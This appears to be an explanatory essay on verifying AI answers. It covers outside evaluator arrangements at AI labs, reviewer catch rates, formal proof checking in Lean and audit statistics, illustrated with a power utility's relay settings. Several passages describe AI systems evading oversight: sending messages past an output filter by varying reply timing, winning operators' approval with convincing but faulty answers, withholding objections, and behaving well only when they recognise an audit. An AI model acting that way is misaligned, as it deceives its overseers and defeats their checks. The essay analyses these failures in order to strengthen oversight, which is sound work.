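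Anthropic found its fourth incident because it had to hand its files to somebody else, which is a good practical argument for outside review. Its agreement with METR gives investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on these incidents, though the list is not a complete record of its work.

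Outside reviewers have also disagreed in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's and let them publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, quoted people who said that within weeks both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach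 competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic has since partly fulfilled its pledge. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start on more limited terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow assignment and needs permission to publish.

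Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike those banks, Anthropic chooses its evaluators. The first it named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, with which Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

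Even when reviewers have deep access, the public may not see the evidence. In a separate project, METR spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That reason is much weaker for the evidence for ending a suspension, because a company could publish how many escape attempts its monitor stopped without telling anyone how to train a better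 model.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

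In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October raised similar objections. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

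The reported terms at both companies cover what evaluators may see and publish. None of the accounts mentions evaluators having the power to delay a restart, so if OpenAI stopped training again, it could still resume before an evaluator had examined the repairs. Illinois will make some outside review compulsory from January 2028, when developers of the most advanced models will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

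## What can these procedures guarantee about an answer?

If the utility's engineers regain access and the next relay answer passes every gate, the utility can be confident about who asked the question and fairly confident about how much information left the session. It can be less confident that the answer is correct, and least confident about how the model will answer next time.

| Guarantee | What supports it | What it assumes |
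|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and what they asked | Approval records, fingerprints, the terminal's log | Nobody stole a key, altered the log or reached the model by another route |
| How much information left the session | A list or range of permitted answers | Nothing leaves except through the terminal's filter |
| Whether this answer is correct | Output review or, for some questions, a machine-checked proof | The reviewer can recognise a bad answer, or the proof is about the right statement |
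| How the system will answer next time | Audits of earlier answers | Future questions resemble past ones, and the model stays the same |

### Records and limits on information

An approval record can show that somebody used a particular approver's key to approve an exact text at a certain time. This guarantee is strong because software can check it without any information about electricity. But a matching fingerprint doesn't mean the contents are right, since last year's load forecast matches its own fingerprint just as well as this year's does.

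Software can also enforce a limit on how much information each answer carries. The terminal's range filter lets through at most about 14.5 bits per answer, however capable the model is. The limit fails if information can get out another way. For example, an engineer who reads the model's explanation on the screen will remember some of it, and a capable model could send a message by varying how long it takes to reply.

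A utility with both guarantees can still install a bad setting. The risky threshold of 650 amperes would pass the filter, and the log would accurately record who asked for it.

### Why approval is not proof of correctness

An output reviewer's approval means only that the reviewer's checks found no reason to stop the answer. If the reviewer never simulated a fault at the far end of the line, the approval provides no evidence about such a fault.

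People easily overestimate what an approval means when the reviewers are eminent. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. The group examining the result includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. According to smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group stressed in an open letter that taking part does not certify the result. A day before the announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians advised AI companies not to choose in advance which experts see results first, partly because a company can benefit from the experts' reputation that way.

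The same thing can happen on a small scale at the utility, where a field engineer who sees "approved by two engineers" may assume they tested everything. The record is more useful if it lists what the reviewers did, such as which faults they simulated and where they found the backup relay's delay.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

Approval is even weaker evidence when the system has learned to obtain it. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem for BoMAI, their sealed-room design. BoMAI's reward is the operator's rating, so it has an incentive to give a convincing solution. This selects for correct solutions only to the extent that the operator can recognise them.

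For example, an operator who never looks up the backup relay will rate delays of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds equally, so the system gains nothing by choosing the right one. If no setting meets the utility's conditions, an operator who wants the job finished may even rate a plausible setting that doesn't work above the disappointing correct answer. The problem isn't confined to this theoretical design, because developers also train today's language models partly on people's ratings.

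Cohen and colleagues suggest using the system to train the people who judge its answers. Suppose the operators discover that a convincing solution was faulty. They now understand the problem better, and a team of them asks for a new proposal. In the next episode, the team asks the AI for the best argument that this proposal will fail. If the argument persuades them, they reject the proposal and are better prepared to judge the next one. The idea comes from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

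This can work well when an objection is easy to check. If the AI objects that the backup relay waits 0.6 seconds, not 0.7, an engineer can look it up in a minute. But the AI's reward for the objection also depends on convincing the operators, so the AI has the same incentive to raise a persuasive but false objection to a sound proposal. If the objection is about how the network would behave in a rare kind of storm, the operators may be no better at judging it than they were at judging the proposal.

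The method also starts only after somebody notices a fault. Cohen and colleagues argue that because such deception isn't dangerous, operators can keep adjusting the system until it works. They add that this would not be a viable response to failures that threaten humanity's existence. Their premise is reasonable for a research proposal that people can discard, but a utility may learn that its solution is faulty from a blackout.

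The AI must also have no stake in its earlier answer. BoMAI would criticise its own proposal freely because it maximises only the current episode's reward. A model with longer-term aims might withhold the most important objection. Cohen and colleagues call their discussion of these points informal and don't prove that the operators' judgement would improve.

### How many bad answers get through

Since reviewers will miss some bad answers, an organisation needs to know how many it is releasing. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are bad. There are then 200 bad answers and 9,800 good ones. If the reviewers wrongly stop 5% of the good answers, they stop 490 and release 9,310. The number of bad answers they release depends on the catch rate:

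| Review | Bad answers released | All answers released | Bad share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10,000 | 2.00% |
| 50% catch rate | 100 | 9,410 | 1.06% |
| 90% catch rate | 20 | 9,330 | 0.21% |

In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the bad share of released answers is

> b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

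With the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, the result would be about 1.8%, hardly better than no review.

The quality of the model matters as much as the quality of the review. If 20% of the answers were bad, reviewers who caught 90% of them would release 200 bad answers among 7,800, or about 2.6%. That is worse than releasing the first model's answers without any review. Harder questions probably raise the share of bad answers and lower the catch rate, so an organisation can't apply figures from its routine questions to its most important ones.

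A rejection is also weak evidence that an answer is bad. At a 90% catch rate, reviewers stop 670 answers, of which 490 (73%) are good. Requesters will notice this and may press reviewers to let more through.

These percentages are averages over many answers. A bad share of 0.21% still leaves 20 bad answers in circulation, and nobody knows which they are. An organisation measures its catch rate on errors it knows about, so the rate may be much lower for errors the model has made convincing.

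### What a proof checker verifies

Answers that come with a formal proof have the strongest guarantee of correctness. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and results already proved. This check doesn't depend on the motives of whoever wrote the proof or on how persuasive the explanation is, so the output reviewer can ignore the model's explanation and still be sure that the proof is valid.

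Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, proposed connecting computer algebra systems to theorem provers as a research programme for oracle safety. They regarded computer algebra systems, which calculate things like integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. They worried that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in a mathematical tool to give answers that are hard to verify, even if those flaws might do little harm on their own. At the time, writing a formal proof was often more work than doing the mathematics, but AI systems now write many of these proofs.

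Formal checking can find errors that careful readers miss. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a printing error in a published theorem behind MIP\* = RE, a famous result about computation with quantum entanglement. The printed version required *k* to be at least *md*, but a later step needs *k* to be at least 400*md*. The formal proof uses the corrected condition and reaches the same conclusion.

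A Lean file can run without errors and still prove less than it appears to, because Lean lets a writer put the word "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof or declare the difficult part as a new axiom. Reviewers can catch both by tracing everything a theorem depends on. LeanTrail, a tool described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), searches for missing proofs automatically, without an AI model. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used Lean to list the axioms behind each main theorem and found only the three that Lean's standard mathematical library uses throughout.

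The remaining assumption is that the kernel and the computer running it work correctly. An organisation can make this fairly safe by running the check itself instead of relying on the model provider's statement that the proof passed.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how results with formal proofs differ from those without. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

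OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722 of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The article also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the majority of results that have no Lean proof.

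Even an answer labelled "has a Lean proof" may lack a formal proof of its main result. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent. Xie recorded a formal proof of the main result for 19 of them, but inspected two of those only partially. In five others, the formal proof covered only a companion result. In one family, the claimed results include both the symmetric and the general case of the Mahler conjecture, a problem in geometry, but the Lean label covers only the symmetric case. Xie based these labels on reading the files and didn't run any of the Lean code. OpenAI's own catalogue marks the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked".

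People have examined an earlier and much smaller set more closely. In August OpenAI released ten results and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error in any principal result, although one reviewer could not regard some of the analysis as fully checked. The auditors also withdrew a criticism because software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Their objection was sound for the altered formula but didn't apply to the manuscript. An output reviewer who works from copied text could make the same kind of mistake if copying dropped a minus sign.

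### Does the formal statement match the question?

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what the requester asked. Suppose somebody formalises this claim about the substation: "Every relay whose delay is below 0.3 seconds and above 0.5 seconds is safe." No delay can be both, so the claim is true only because it covers no relays. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the utility would learn nothing about whether its relays are safe.

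Real projects contain errors like this. *h1* (2026) describes a formal version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, an open problem about four-dimensional shapes, that omitted a standard condition excluding certain badly behaved spaces. Someone then proved in Lean that the statement was false as written, which settled nothing about the real problem. The paper also describes tasks in which a solver could make the target statement trivially true by editing a definition that the statement used. In a query session, the requester should therefore lock the statement and all its definitions before the model sees them, and the approver should include them in the approved text.

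A statement can also change while the proof is being written. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports that an AI system added two assumptions to a theorem from 2003 while formalising it. One was that the problem has a solution. The other was that the steps of the method shrink towards zero, which the original proof used but the printed theorem didn't list. The additions were faithful to the original proof, but nobody showed that the second one follows from the listed conditions, so the machine-checked theorem may cover fewer cases than the printed one. The statement should go back for approval after such a change, as it would after any other material change.

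The most prominent mismatch concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI released a paper with a claimed solution to a prize problem about these equations, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code often places stronger conditions on the functions involved than the corresponding results in the paper do. They concluded that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written one is correct.

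The result may still be true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean version to establish that the theorem is true if Hansen is right, but they can't assume that a computer has checked a step they want to reuse from the written paper.

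The formal statement can also be correct but answer a different question from the one posed. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, and described this as part of another prize problem. The Lean code appeared later. A critic's blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that OpenAI has proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. The kernel can't settle this dispute, which is about what the people who set the problem meant by "existence".

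### Checking the match

One way to check a formal statement is to translate it back into plain English. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* used one AI model to translate each Lean statement, with instructions to reproduce any errors instead of repairing them, and another to compare the result with the original. This check found a missing condition in one draft theorem and a missing part of the conclusion in another, and the researchers corrected both.

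*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models judge whether a formal version matches the mathematics it is supposed to express. It used 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, of which 110 were mismatches and 87 were sound. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the cases correctly. This figure and the paper's other main score imply that the model caught 92 of the 110 mismatches (84%) and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 sound versions (18%).

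The answer depends on both a proof kernel that accepts no invalid proof and an AI reviewer that misses one mismatch in six. The true miss rate may be higher, because another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels and a person reviewed only the cases where its labels were uncertain. If both models make the same mistake, the benchmark won't reveal it.

Much of the difficulty comes from definitions stored elsewhere in a project. If a theorem applies to every "admissible" function, a reader has to find the definition of "admissible" to know which functions it covers. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem whose meaning involves 227 linked items. A tool selected 14 of them for a person to read, which is manageable and much less work than reading the whole proof. Qiu and colleagues also note that one of OpenAI's manuscripts requires a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version omits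 this requirement. OpenAI's documentation discloses the omission.

A formal proof could help the grid operator particularly when the model replies that no set of relay settings meets all the conditions. If the model proposes settings for 200 relays, engineers can check each gap by subtraction. They can't check a claim of impossibility that way, and trying every combination could take too long. A machine-checked proof would show that the claim is correct for the numbers in the file, provided that the formal conditions are the utility's real ones. If one relay's recorded delay is out of date, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion may be wrong for the actual network.

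### Rice's theorem

No general test can examine a model once and establish that all its answers can be trusted. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. For any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property.

Take the property "never proposes a delay above 0.3 seconds", and suppose somebody had a test that decided it for every program. Choose any program P and any input *x*, and write a new program Q that does two things:

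1. It runs P on *x* and ignores the result.
2. It then proposes a delay of 0.4 seconds.

Q proposes the bad delay if P eventually stops and proposes nothing if P runs forever, so testing Q would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the supposed test can't exist.

A reviewer can still check a single answer. If the answer is "0.4 seconds", the reviewer can compare it with 0.3 and reject it without knowing how the model would answer any other question. A Lean proof is also a finite text, and the kernel checks it line by line.

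Engineers can also prove some properties of particular programs. If the terminal's filter rejects every delay above 0.3 seconds, an engineer can prove from the filter's few lines of code that the model and filter together will never release a longer one, whatever the model does. This method works only for properties that the filter can check in each answer. Nobody knows how to write a filter that rejects every setting that would fail in an unusual storm.

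Rice's theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A real model has limited memory and accepts questions of limited length, so in principle testers could try every possible question. In practice they can try only a sample, because there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible questions of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000.

### What 300 clean audits establish

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of what a clean sample is worth. If *n* independent audits find no fault, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To derive it, find the fault rate *p* at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

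> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean audits, the limit is about 1%, because if one answer in 100 were faulty, all 300 audits would come out clean only about one time in 20.

The rule assumes that the auditors recognise every fault in the answers they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles:

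| Clean audits | Limit if auditors recognise every fault | Limit if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A fault rate just under 1% would still allow nearly 100 faulty answers in the next 10,000. The utility needs ten times as many audits to lower the limit tenfold, so it can't use this method to show that failures are as rare as one in a million.

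The rule also depends on future questions resembling past ones. Three hundred clean answers about single relays are little help in judging a plan for 200 relays at once. An attacker with an engineer's password will ask atypical questions, looking for ones the model handles badly. A misaligned model is harder still, because it might behave well whenever it recognises an audit, and some models can already recognise simulated tests. Auditors can reduce this problem by examining real answers chosen at random after the session, so that nothing in the question shows whether the answer will be audited.

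At one session a week, the utility would need almost six years to collect 300 answers, and the provider would probably replace the model several times before then. The utility could instead put 300 old questions to the current version and have an engineer review the answers as a batch, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each. If the engineer finds one fault, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Correcting that fault changes the system, so the utility would then have to restart the count.
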